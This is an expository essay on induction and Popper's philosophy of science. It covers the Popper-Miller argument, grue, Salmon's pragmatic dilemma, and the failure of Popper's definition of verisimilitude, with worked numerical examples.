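Gillies, who had tried to make Popper's rule for statistical tests exact, defended the argument in 1986 in a form that avoids the disputed premise. He argued that because "h or e" follows logically from e, any support e gives it must be purely deductive. Any Bayesian inductive support for h would have to lie in the support e gives to "h or not-e", and that support is never positive.

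The next table applies the split to five claims, not all of them about the urn. The evidence in each row is the same: drawing two white balls, which has a prior probability of 0.4.

| Claim (h) | Before | After | Total support | Support for "h or e" | Support for "h or not-e" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The urn is all white | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| The third ball will be white | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.3 | −0.15 |
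| A coin tossed next door lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| The first ball was black | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| A contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The evidence refutes the claim that the first ball was black, yet on Gillies's account it also gives that claim 0.2 of purely deductive support. A contradiction gets 0.6, as much as the hypothesis that the urn is all white. Townsend raised this difficulty in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989). The other half of the split has a problem too. Two white balls are irrelevant to a coin next door, yet the argument implies that they count against the part of "heads" that goes beyond them. A negative figure for "h or not-e" therefore does not show that the evidence counts against anything in particular.

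I. J. Good also found it suspicious that e always implies a part of h, even when it refutes h. Intellectual Mathematics defends Popper and Miller with an example from geometry. Suppose h is Euclidean geometry, which consists of the parallel postulate and some other axioms, and the evidence e is that the other axioms hold and the parallel postulate does not. Then h is false, but "h or e" is equivalent to the other axioms, and it makes sense to keep them. The trouble again comes from "h or not-e", which here means only that if the other axioms hold, so does the parallel postulate. Pythagoras's theorem does not follow from that statement alone, though it is part of the content of Euclidean geometry that goes beyond the evidence.

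So a refuted hypothesis can have a true part, and evidence can establish that part. Gillies's step from there to a quantity of deductive support is harder to defend. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, argues that deductive support has no degrees, since evidence either implies a statement or does not. To show this, he constructs two cases, which could represent two people who consider the same hypothesis and evidence but start with different probabilities. The evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.6 for the first person and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.6 for the second. For both, the probability of "h or not-e" falls by 0.2. The only difference is that the probability of "h or e" rises by 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The logical relations are the same for both people, so they cannot explain why the evidence supports the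 hypothesis for one and counts against it for the other.

### Other ways to divide a hypothesis

In 1987 Popper and Miller gave another reason for focusing on "h or not-e". Once e is known, h and "h or not-e" are either both true or both false. They argued that genuinely inductive support should be the same for two statements that are equivalent given the evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi held a similar principle. Yet in the urn example the probability of h rises by 0.3, while that of "h or not-e" falls by 0.3. Popper and Miller attributed the difference to "deductive contamination", meaning the consequences that h shares with e. Since "h or not-e" shares none, they took its fall in probability as the pure measure of inductive support.

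Intellectual Mathematics tests this principle on a refuted hypothesis. After two white balls, "the first ball was black" and "at least one of the first two balls was black" are both false, so they are equivalent given the evidence. The first claim's probability falls by 0.4 and the second's by 0.6. If their inductive support is the same, the first claim, though refuted, must again have received 0.2 of deductive support to make up the difference. A Bayesian can explain the difference more simply, since the two claims started with different probabilities and both fell to zero.

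There are also other ways to split h whose supports add up correctly. "The urn is all white" is equivalent to the combination of two statements:

- At least one of the first two balls is white.
- Either the urn is all white or the first two balls are both black.

The evidence implies the first of these and raises its probability from 0.8 to 1. It does not imply the second, but raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.5. The total support is again 0.3, but now both contributions are positive. Popper and Miller would call the second statement contaminated, because it shares with the evidence the consequence that the first two balls match. That answer relies on the definition of independence that made positive inductive support impossible. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey preferred divisions in which the supports for the parts do not add up to the support for the whole. For instance, "the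 first three balls are white" divides naturally into a claim about the first two and a claim about the third. These gain 0.6 and 0.15, while the combination gains only 0.45.

J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman drew the opposite conclusion about support by dividing h into "h and e" and "h and not-e", exactly one of which is true if h is. In the urn example, the whole gain of 0.3 then goes to "h and e", which the evidence does not imply. *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction* rejects this reply because h implies neither statement, so they are not parts of h.

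The British philosopher Michael Redhead connected the theorem with a more general oddity, that evidence can support a hypothesis while counting against one of its consequences. Two white balls, for example, support "the urn is all white" but count against its consequence "h or not-e". The consequence is still at least as probable as the hypothesis after the evidence, but its probability can fall while the hypothesis's rises, because the changes also depend on the starting probabilities. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) argues that the theorem amounts to little more than this oddity. If the supports for the two parts of h must add up to the support for h, and the part that e implies gets more support than h does, the other part's support must be negative. This would be true of any measure of support, probabilistic or not.

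*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* is more sympathetic to Popper and Miller and counts their result among the reasons for replacing the probability of a hypothesis with its possibility. In this framework every uncertain hypothesis starts with a guaranteed minimum support of zero, and evidence can raise the minimum for "h or not-e". For example, ten successes in ten trials raise it if h is "the success rate is at least 80%". "h or not-e" cannot lose support when e turns out to be true, because not-e was never given a prior probability that could count in the statement's favour.

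### When a higher probability is no prediction

Popper and Miller were right to suspect that a hypothesis can become more probable without becoming a better guide to anything unobserved. The probability of the claim "the first two balls are white and the coin next door lands heads" also rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the two balls turn out to be white, and every figure in its row of the table would match the row for "the urn is all white". But the chance of heads is still 0.5, so the entire increase comes from checking the part about the balls. The two hypotheses differ only in how the evidence affects their untested predictions, and the Popper–Miller formula leaves that effect out.

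Popper drew a related conclusion in 1985. When several hypotheses imply the same evidence, that evidence multiplies the probability of each by 1/p(e), which is 2.5 in this example, so their ranking stays the same. He called this "shattering". He illustrated it with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which he took to fit the evidence available in 1917 equally well. A Bayesian can agree, since a result that both theories predict is no reason to prefer either. The 1919 eclipse measurements could change the ranking because the theories predicted different deflections of starlight.

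## Choosing among theories that have not been refuted

The 1919 eclipse counted against Newton's theory because Newton's theory and Einstein's predicted different deflections of starlight near the sun. The eclipse could not count against a theory that agrees with Einstein's about every eclipse so far but predicts no deflection at the next one. Nobody believes such a theory, but it is easy to construct, and no observation so far refutes it.

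A coin example shows how general the problem is. Suppose someone will toss a coin twenty times, and let a "law" be any possible sequence of all twenty results. There are 2^20 such laws, and each toss refutes half of those that remain.

| Tosses observed | Laws not yet refuted | Predict heads next | Predict tails next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
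| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first nineteen tosses refute 99.9998% of the laws, and the two that remain predict opposite results for the last toss. For every law that fits the first n − 1 results, another fits them equally well and predicts the opposite nth result.

Laws in the form of equations raise the same problem. If a quantity measures 2, 4 and 6 at times 1, 2 and 3, the law y = 2x fits. So does y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three times. At time 4 the first law predicts 8 and the second predicts 8 + 6c, which can be any number, depending on c. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon concludes in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that people who may choose freely among unrefuted generalisations can predict whatever they like.

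### Green and grue

The natural objection to the longer formula is that it is contrived, but the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how hard it is to say what "contrived" means. He invented the word "grue" for an object that is either green and examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same record fits both "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined on or after that date.

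"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. An object is "bleen" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "examined before 2100 and grue, or not examined before 2100 and bleen".

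Popper's measure of corroboration gives the two laws the same score, because both imply that the emeralds found so far would be green and Popper gives every law a prior probability of zero. The tests of one law were also no more severe than the tests of the other, since a blue emerald in 1950 would have refuted both.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words, such as "green", that people have often used in successful predictions. A Popperian cannot accept this, because it takes past success as a guide to the future.

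### What counts against an untested rival

Popper thought that observation alone can sometimes decide between two theories, especially when a crucial experiment is possible, but that scientists generally need a critical discussion as well. *Realism and the Aim of Science* (Popper, 1983) lists some of the questions for this discussion: whether a theory solves the problem it was meant to solve, whether it explains anything, how testable it is, and whether it only shifts the problem with an untestable ad hoc assumption. Popper compares Kepler's ellipses with Plato's doctrine that the planets have souls. Both are compatible with observation, but Plato's doctrine is compatible only because no observation could conflict with it.

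This rules out planetary souls but not the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, which is as testable as its rival, since in 2100 anyone can dig up a new stone and look at it. Nor is it ad hoc in Popper's sense, because nobody introduced it to save a refuted hypothesis and it makes a new prediction.

A better Popperian objection is that the grue law solves no problem. It explains nothing that "All emeralds are green" leaves unexplained, and it raises the new question of why the date of an examination should affect a stone's colour. Popper says something similar about the possibility of the laws of mechanics changing overnight. Scientists would then need a new theory from which the old laws follow as an approximation, together with an account of the circumstances that brought about the change, because merely recording the change would mean accepting a miracle.

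The physicist David Deutsch developed this argument in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Adding an unexplained exception to an explanatory theory spoils the explanation, so scientists can reject the result without testing it. This fits what physicists do, and it doesn't protect established theories too much. Einstein's theory also departed from Newton's in certain conditions, but it explained why. Hall adjusted the law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit without giving such an explanation.

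Whether rejecting a theory as a bad explanation amounts to judging it implausible depends on what the theory was wanted for. A chemist who wants to understand emeralds can reject the grue law as a bad explanation without making any claim about the stones of 2100. A jeweller planning her stock for that year needs to know what colour they will be, and a bad explanation can still make true predictions. If she expects green stones because the grue law is a bad explanation, she is assuming that the world tends to fit good explanations, and no emerald examined so far supports that assumption over its rivals. Deutsch can reply that she infers nothing from the past, because she deduces her forecast from the only theory that has survived criticism. She does deduce the forecast, but she still had to choose the premise, and she chose it partly because of the sort of law she expected. A Bayesian makes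 the same choice by giving the grue law a low prior probability, and has no more evidence for that choice than the jeweller has.

### Salmon's dilemma

Salmon begins with a story about a physicist on an aeroplane who saw a boy holding a helium balloon and predicted that it would move forward when the plane accelerated. A stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that it wouldn't, and she lost. Whichever way the balloon moved, the experiment would have been an informative test of the hypothesis that all loose objects move towards the back of the cabin, but the physicist needed a true prediction to win the bet. Salmon also mentions the scientists who built the first atomic pile, in Chicago. They had to predict whether the chain reaction would stay under control, and they too needed their prediction to be true.

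Popper treated corroboration as only a record of past tests. Salmon argues that if this record implies nothing about the future, it gives no reason to act on the best-corroborated theory rather than on any other unrefuted one. If it does give such a reason, he argues, then past success counts as evidence of future success, and Popper is relying on induction. Salmon stresses that he is asking why there is any reason to act on the best-corroborated theory, not asking for certainty.

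John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's in London, replied that a person who has to act on one of two theories, when the possible gains and losses are the same for both, should choose the better corroborated one because he has nothing else to go on. Salmon points out that he could also toss a coin, or count the letters in each theory and take the shorter. Watkins must have meant that the person has no other rational basis for choosing, but that assumes corroboration is a rational basis, which is the point in dispute.

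Popper replies in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that we should not rely on any theory, since nobody can show that a theory is true, but that we should prefer the best-tested theory as a basis for action. He calls this choice rational because "I do not know of anything more 'rational' than a well-conducted critical discussion". Salmon parodies this argument. If Hume's sceptic is right, he says, no method of prediction is more justified than another, so it isn't irrational to believe the predictions in Chinese fortune cookies, because nothing is more rational.

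Popper also suggested that people should criticise the proposed action itself, without first choosing a theory. He argued that a proposal that ignores the best tested theories will not survive this criticism. But a critic could also attack a medical treatment on phrenological grounds, by appealing to the shape of the patient's skull. Popper's reason for drawing on medicine instead is that medical methods have themselves withstood severe criticism, which is again a fact about the past.

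Salmon concedes that a statement about corroboration contains no prediction. But the instruction to act on the best-corroborated theory determines which predictions people rely on when their lives are at stake, just as a "No smoking" sign affects what happens in a room even though it contains no prediction. Salmon thinks this instruction needs a defence that Popper never gives.

In *Realism and the Aim of Science* Popper admits that his theory would break down if he counted past success as evidence of future success, and he refuses to do so. He observes that scientists have very rarely reversed a thorough verdict that one theory is better than another, but he refuses to conclude that they will rarely do so in future, because our problems may become too hard for us or our intellects may decline.

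Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence really came from his realism, which includes the belief that the world contains regularities. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a defence of Popper, replies that realism is itself a conjecture and that the existence of regularities implies nothing about the status of any particular law. The reply is correct, but it also means that realism cannot help anyone choose between two laws, because all emeralds being grue would be a regularity too.

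### Lakatos's inductive principle

In papers of 1968 and 1974, Lakatos argued that Popper had described the rules of a game without connecting success in the game with truth. He asked Popper to openly adopt an inductive principle, a metaphysical conjecture that theories which do better by these rules tend to be closer to the truth. Popper granted that there might be a "whiff" of inductivism in his realism, but he did not make the principle part of his method.

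Adding the principle would close the gap in the argument, but it has unrefuted rivals, such as the principle that well-corroborated theories have been approaching the truth until now and will start to mislead people tomorrow. Lakatos admitted that his solution was thin. With it, people who act on science can at least see what they are assuming.

### Reasons for believing

The philosopher Alan Musgrave, who studied under Popper, thinks that Popper can reject induction and still tell people what to believe. In *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction* (2004) he traces Hume's sceptical conclusion to two premises, that induction is invalid and that it is reasonable to believe only what one can justify. Musgrave accepts the first and rejects the second.

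Musgrave (2006), in *Responses*, separates the act of believing something from the thing believed. A person may have a good reason for believing a theory even if that reason does not show the theory to be true or even probable. If she has tried hard to refute it and failed, that is a reason to think it true for now, though she should give it up if a later test refutes it. Similarly, someone who sees what looks like an owl fly past reasonably believes that there was an owl, even if the belief is false because somebody had thrown a stuffed pigeon.

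The dispute is over why a failure to refute a theory should be a reason to believe it if it doesn't make the theory any more likely to be true. Musgrave notes that there are other reasons of this sort. Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the better bet, gives a reason to believe in God that isn't evidence that God exists. But the wager promises a benefit, and Musgrave doesn't say what the benefit of believing an unrefuted theory is.

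Musgrave defends his principle by pointing out that it has withstood criticism, and he admits that this is circular. He also admits that a circular argument could support the principle that people should believe anything in a paper by him, as long as one of his papers states that principle. He calls this second principle crazy, but thinks every general principle of reasonable belief is in the same position, so circularity is no special objection to his.

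Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, denies this. She imagines a complete catalogue of books in print, with a statement on its first page that people should trust it about which books are in print. Anyone can check how carefully its compilers contacted the publishers, and a sloppy catalogue with the same statement would fail that check. Methods for choosing beliefs can be checked in the same way, by finding out how often they lead people to accept false claims. Musgrave must have some such check in mind when he calls the rule about his own papers crazy.

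Mayo then applies the check to his principle. A theory counts as best tested if it has done better than its existing rivals, but it may have no rivals, or only rivals that have hardly been tested. So a theory can be the best tested so far even though nobody has seriously looked for its errors. She would accept a claim only when the test would very probably have shown it to be false if it were.

For claims about measurable quantities, Mayo's stricter standard repairs a serious weakness in rules that compare theories only with one another. It helps less with grue, because no test before 2100 could have shown that "All emeralds are green" is false if the unexamined stones are blue. Mayo has to treat the claim about future stones as untested or assume that the examined stones are a fair sample.

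### Doing without reasons

Unlike Musgrave, David Miller gives up reasons for believing as well. In *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, Miller (2007) holds that justification is impossible, useless and unnecessary. In his view, people may adopt any theory or plan they like and are irrational only if they keep it after it has failed serious criticism.

David Miller replies to Salmon in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014) that nobody needs to choose a theory to act on. People choose actions, and they use theories only to rule some of them out. The more unrefuted laws an engineer has, the fewer designs she has left to consider, so having many laws makes her choice easier.

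That is true of laws she accepts together, but the laws in Salmon's problem contradict one another. If she tests her designs against y = 2x and also against every variant that agrees with it so far, every design will conflict with at least one variant. Miller holds that an accepted hypothesis stays accepted until experience conflicts with it. By that rule, someone who had started with the grue law would be entitled to keep it until 2100.

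Danny Frederick (2020) argues in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* that it is rational to act on the best tested theory and equally rational to act against it. In his view, Popper contradicted himself by requiring people to act on that theory while encouraging scientists to try to refute it, since trying to refute a theory means acting against it. He cites Galileo, who built a telescope although the best optical theory of the time, Kepler's, ruled it out, and Edison, who made an electric light that scientific opinion considered impossible.

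This is more consistent than Popper's position. But Galileo risked only some glass and his time, so being wrong would have done him little harm. Frederick remarks that there are many ways to try to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies other than jumping out of a tenth-storey window. Jumping is a bad choice only if the law is likely enough to hold this time, and Frederick's version of falsificationism does not allow him to say that it is.

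The Australian philosopher David Stove went further in *Popper and After* (1982), calling Popper an irrationalist. If evidence never gives anyone a reason to believe a theory, then there is no good reason to believe any part of science, which Stove thought absurd. He traced the mistake to the assumption that only a deductively valid argument can give a reason for its conclusion. Miller described most human knowledge as "unjustified untrue unbelief". Musgrave came close to agreeing with Stove about Miller, writing that if Miller has understood critical rationalism correctly, it is another name for irrationalism.

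Stove's charge of irrationality is unfair to part of Popper's view. An irrational person ignores objections, whereas Popper and Miller require people to drop whatever criticism has refuted, and so to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, or to reject a treatment that has failed its trials. The charge is stronger where several theories have survived, because Popper then has no objection left to raise against any of them. But rejecting Popper's assumption about reasons doesn't show which other arguments are good. In *The Rationality of Induction* (1986), Stove argued that most large samples resemble the population they come from, so a large sample probably does. This is sound for a random sample, but the emeralds that people have examined are not a random sample of emeralds past and future, since all of them were examined before 2100.

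### A drug with two surviving hypotheses

Suppose a doctor is considering a new drug for an 84-year-old patient. Hypothesis A is that the drug is safe for everyone, and hypothesis B is that it damages the hearts of people over 80. No trial has included anyone over 80, so both hypotheses have survived every test. The drug would be worth +10 to the patient if A is true and −100 if B is true. Leaving the illness untreated would be worth 0, and the doctor is sure that one of the two hypotheses is true.

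Let q be the probability of B. The expected value of the drug is its value in each case, weighted by the probability of that case:

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q

This is above zero only if q is below 10/110, or 1/11. A doctor should therefore prescribe the drug if they think the probability of harm is one in twenty, but not if they think it is one in five. The doctor cannot get either probability from the fact that both hypotheses have survived their tests.

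Popper's formula for corroboration doesn't supply one either. The table uses the same numbers as the earlier corroboration table. Both hypotheses predicted the trial results, which had a probability of 0.1, and only the prior probability of B changes.

| Prior of A | Prior of B | Corroboration of A | Corroboration of B | Probability of harm | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
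| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.17 | −8.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.02 | +7.8 |

In the last two rows, A is the better corroborated hypothesis, so Popper would advise acting on it and giving the drug. This is a good bet in one row and a bad one in the other, although the corroboration of B differs by only 0.01 between them. If the doctor follows Popper and gives both hypotheses a prior of zero, they both score 0.82 and Popper's advice does not favor either one.

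The doctor could withhold the drug to avoid the worst possible outcome, whatever its probability. But if she followed that rule consistently, she would never prescribe anything, because for every drug, including those that millions of people have taken safely, there is an unrefuted hypothesis that the next dose will kill the patient.

A better Popperian suggestion is to test the drug on people over 80, and everyone should agree to that if there is time. If B is replaced by the claim that the drug harms a particular proportion of older patients, the trial can also give the doctor a figure without any prior probability. If that proportion were 1/11, the chance that none of twenty older patients would be harmed is about 15%, and for a hundred patients it is less than one in 10,000. So if a trial of a hundred finds no harm, the claim that fewer than 1 in 11 are harmed has passed a severe test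 in Mayo's sense. The doctor still has to assume that her patient is like the people in the trial.

Miller recognises that science sometimes provides well-tested frequencies of success and failure. Common sense then recommends the action that has succeeded most often. He asks whether a Popperian can endorse that recommendation, but doesn't claim to have a full answer. He concedes that Popper's philosophy has no developed account of decisions under uncertainty and risk, and calls this perhaps the hardest question it faces.

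If the patient cannot wait for a new trial, a Bayesian doctor can still do the calculation. But her answer depends on whether she gave B a prior of 0.01 or 0.001, and the existing trials cannot settle that choice because both hypotheses predicted their results.

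## Comparing theories that have been refuted

Observations have refuted both Newton's theory of gravity, which engineers still use to calculate the paths of spacecraft, and Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler's third law gives the time a planet takes to circle the sun based only on its average distance from the sun, ignoring the planet's mass. Jupiter is heavy enough to pull the sun noticeably, so the law makes its twelve-year orbit about two days too long. Newton's theory accounts for the two days, and astronomers agree that it is the better theory.

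A refutation cannot explain the preference for Newton's theory over Kepler's, since it shows only that a theory is false, and both theories are false. Each has a posterior probability of 0, and Popper's formula for corroboration gives each a score of −1, as it does any refuted hypothesis. Newton's theory passed tests that Kepler's failed, but it has since failed others. If every past theory has turned out to be false, Popper also has to explain how science has made progress.

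### Popper's definition

Popper had sometimes written that science gets nearer to the truth, but always with what he called "a twinge of bad conscience", because the phrase seemed too vague. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, he tried to make the idea exact and called it verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth.

He started from the fact that false statements have true consequences. If today is Monday, "Today is Tuesday" is false, but it implies "Today is not Wednesday", which is true. A theory A is closer to the truth than a theory B if either of these conditions holds:

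- A has all of B's true consequences and at least one more, and it has no false consequence that B lacks.
- A lacks at least one of B's false consequences and adds no new ones, and it has all of B's true consequences.

On Popper's definition of verisimilitude, the theory closest to the truth would imply every true statement and no false ones. Verisimilitude is therefore very different from probability, which is highest for tautologies. Popper suspected that people who thought science aimed at probability were confusing the two ideas, and pointed out that the German word for "probable", *wahrscheinlich*, originally meant something like "resembling the truth".

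Popper thought that a scientist could only guess which of two theories was closer to the truth and then criticise the guess, but he considered it a good sign if one theory had passed tests that the other failed. He argued that Newton's theory avoids Kepler's known errors and keeps the truths in Kepler's theory, which follows from Newton's "as a first approximation". But Kepler's laws do not strictly follow from Newton's theory, which contradicts them by implying that the planets pull one another off Kepler's ellipses. Popper's definition of closeness to the truth therefore does not obviously apply to his own example.

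### The proof that the definition fails

In 1974 David Miller and the Czech philosopher Pavel Tichý independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives a short version of the proof, with one part for each of Popper's two conditions.

Suppose A and B are both false, and A has a true consequence, a, that B lacks. Since A is false, it also has a false consequence, f. A therefore implies the statement "a and f", which is false because f is. B does not imply "a and f", because if it did, it would imply a. So A has a false consequence that B lacks, and Popper's first condition fails.

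For example, let B be "There are nine planets", which is false because there are eight, and let A be "There are nine planets, and Mars has two moons". A implies a truth that B does not, that Mars has two moons, but it also implies a falsehood that B does not, namely A itself.

Suppose instead that B has a false consequence, g, that A lacks. Let f again be a false consequence of A, and consider the statement "if f, then g". In logic such a statement is false only when f is true and g is false, so here it is true. B implies it, because B implies g. A does not, because A implies f, so if A also implied "if f, then g", it would imply g. B therefore has a true consequence that A lacks, and Popper's second condition fails.

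Someone who believes "There are nine planets, and Mars has one moon" might drop the mistake about Mars and keep the one about the planets. She loses a false consequence, but she also loses "If there are nine planets, Mars has one moon", which counts as true because there are not nine planets.

Popper later wrote that he had accepted the criticism within minutes and wondered why he had not seen the mistake himself. His definition has another consequence that is almost as bad. A tautology has no false consequences and every false theory has some, so a false theory such as Newton's cannot be closer to the truth than "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow".

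Comparing theories only by their true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, would let anyone improve a false theory by adding nonsense to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would then count as closer to the truth than "There are nine planets". It has all the true consequences of the shorter claim and some more, such as "Either there are eight planets or they are all made of green cheese".

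Miller ran into the same difficulty when he tried to define the distance between two theories directly, much as one would between two points. In *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance* (1977), he showed that, on fairly weak assumptions, if one false theory implies another, the one with more content always counts as closer to the truth. He thought there were many reasons to be unhappy with this result.

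### Counting mistakes

The proof relies on consequences such as "If there are nine planets, Mars has one moon", which no astronomer would count as an achievement. One repair is to count only relevant consequences. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner, for instance, count basic claims, their denials, and combinations of these joined by "or". Their method ranks many false theories sensibly, but without further weighting it still ranks every false theory below a tautology.

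Tichý and the Finnish philosopher Risto Hilpinen proposed measuring how much the world would resemble the actual one if a theory were true. Tichý's example was a weather report that covers only whether it is hot, rainy and windy. If it is in fact all three, "not hot, rainy, windy" contains one mistake and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" contains three, so the first report is closer to the truth. Popper's definition cannot rank them, because both are false.

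When a report leaves features open, its distance from the truth is the average number of mistakes across the kinds of weather it allows. "Hot and rainy" allows two kinds, one with no mistakes and one with a single mistake, so its distance is 0.5. A tautology allows all eight kinds, and its distance is 1.5. "Hot, rainy, not windy" is false but has a distance of 1, so a false theory can be closer to the truth than a tautology.

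Averaging also gives odd results. "It is hot or not rainy or windy" has an average distance from the truth of 1.43, while "It is hot or not rainy" has an average of 1.5. Both are true and the second says more, yet it counts as further from the truth. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto avoided this by combining the smallest distance among the possibilities a statement allows with the sum of all their distances. On his measure, though, "not hot, not rainy" scores 3.5 and "not hot, not rainy, not windy" scores 3, so adding another mistake brings the report closer to the truth.

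These difficulties could be a reason to look for a better formula. Miller's main objection would apply to any formula that counts mistakes.

### The same weather in other words

Miller introduced two new words for the weather. "Minnesotan" weather is either both hot and rainy or neither. "Arizonan" weather is either both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, so in the new words it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The table shows three false reports translated into the new words, with their mistakes counted again.

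| Report | Mistakes | The same report in the new words | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The order of the reports by closeness to the truth reverses, although each report describes the same weather in both vocabularies. Truth doesn't change in this way, since a false report stays false in any accurate translation. If closeness to the truth depends on the choice of words, it is hard to see how it could measure scientific progress.

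Complicated definitions are no reason to reject the new words, because the old words can be defined in terms of the new ones equally well, as with "green" and "grue". Someone who grew up with the new words would define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

### Replies to Miller

One reply is that only some words pick out real features of the world. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science should decide which ones do, so the basic terms of the best physics would be the right terms for counting mistakes. This would restore a single ranking, but scientists would need to know the right terms before they could use it. If a forecaster learns only that it is raining, she knows that in the ordinary vocabulary "not hot, rainy, windy" has fewer mistakes than "not hot, not rainy, windy", whether or not it is hot or windy. In Miller's vocabulary, which forecast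 has fewer mistakes depends on whether it is hot.

Defenders of this reply say there may be evidence about which features are real, such as whether they take part in causes and effects. Heat moves a thermometer and rain fills a gauge, while Minnesotan weather seems to do nothing except through the heat and the rain. That is a good reason to prefer the ordinary words here, but the test is harder to apply to fundamental physics, where a new theory often changes the basic terms.

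Tichý replied that the two vocabularies are not really equivalent in meaning. He thought that a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities lie next to it. "Hot, rainy, windy" is one step from "not hot, rainy, windy", but their translations are three steps apart, so the translations cannot both be exact. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback. Two groups of forecasters could watch the same sky and make matching reports, and one group would be close to the truth while the other was far from it.

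Miller also made the argument with numbers. Eyre sets out Popper's version, in which two theories predict the quantities x and y. Two other quantities, p = y − 2x and q = 2y − 3x, contain the same information.

| | x | y | p | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.700 |
| Theory 2 | 0.150 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2.000 |

Theory 1 is closer to the true values of both x and y, and Theory 2 is closer to those of both p and q. Popper wrote that one was tempted to say "physics is tottering". He was sure it wasn't, but knew of no general answer. The problem also arises for some Bayesians, who defend the rules of probability by arguing that degrees of belief should be as accurate as possible. *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2022) raises a variant of Miller's objection against them.

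Eyre answers that scientists judge a gap between prediction and observation by the uncertainty of the measurement. If the errors in measuring x and y are independent and equally large, the errors in p and q are closely linked, because both come from the errors in x and y. Eyre accounts for this link when calculating the misfit between each theory and the measurements. Theory 2's misfit is 7.3 times Theory 1's, whether the calculation uses x and y or p and q.

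The calculation is right, but the ranking depends on which errors are independent. If scientists measured p and q directly, with independent and equal errors, Theory 1's misfit would be about 23 times Theory 2's. Eyre has therefore made the ranking depend on instruments instead of words, which is an improvement because scientists can investigate instruments.

Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, extends this answer to the weather. For example, suppose three instruments detect heat, rain and wind, and each is independently wrong one time in ten. They indicate hot, rainy and windy. If the weather is really "not hot, rainy, windy", one instrument has failed, and the probability of these readings is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.081. If it is really "not hot, not rainy, not windy", all three have failed, and the probability is 0.001. Translating the reports into Miller's vocabulary doesn't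 change either figure. A single faulty thermometer then produces three mistakes, so it is wrong to count them as three separate failures.

But this measures how well a theory agrees with the readings, which is closer to corroboration than to verisimilitude. As the instruments improve, the probabilities of the readings under both false reports fall towards zero, and with perfect instruments the ranking disappears. Eyre accepts this and answers that real measurements are never perfect.

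### Where the debate stands

The theories of verisimilitude that philosophers have developed since 1974 fall roughly into three groups, based on content (as Popper's was), relevant consequences, or likeness between possible worlds. In *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude*, Oddie (2013) proved that adding the requirements of either the content or the consequence approach to a strong version of the likeness approach brings back the defect of Popper's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still largely disagree about which approach is best.

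Romero (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*. He grades only claims that scientists can check, comparing the error in each with a chosen scale, and then averages the grades, weighting each by the claim's relevance to the problem. The grade is not a probability, since a scientist can be certain both that a claim is false and that it is only slightly wrong.

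For example, suppose Newton's theory gets a grade of 1 for the orbits of satellites and 0.5 for the bending of starlight, where it predicts half the true deflection. With equal weights, its overall grade is 0.75. For someone who only launches satellites, starlight is irrelevant, so the grade is 1. Romero's method makes the choice of scales and weights explicit, but he admits that there is no unique way to choose them and that a theory's successes can make up for an important error.

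### Using a theory that is false

An engineer can choose between theories by the size of their errors for the quantities she cares about, without a general measure of closeness to the truth. In Miller's example, someone who needs x and y should use Theory 1, and someone who needs p and q should use Theory 2. These choices are compatible, and the reversal is a problem only for people who want one ranking for every purpose.

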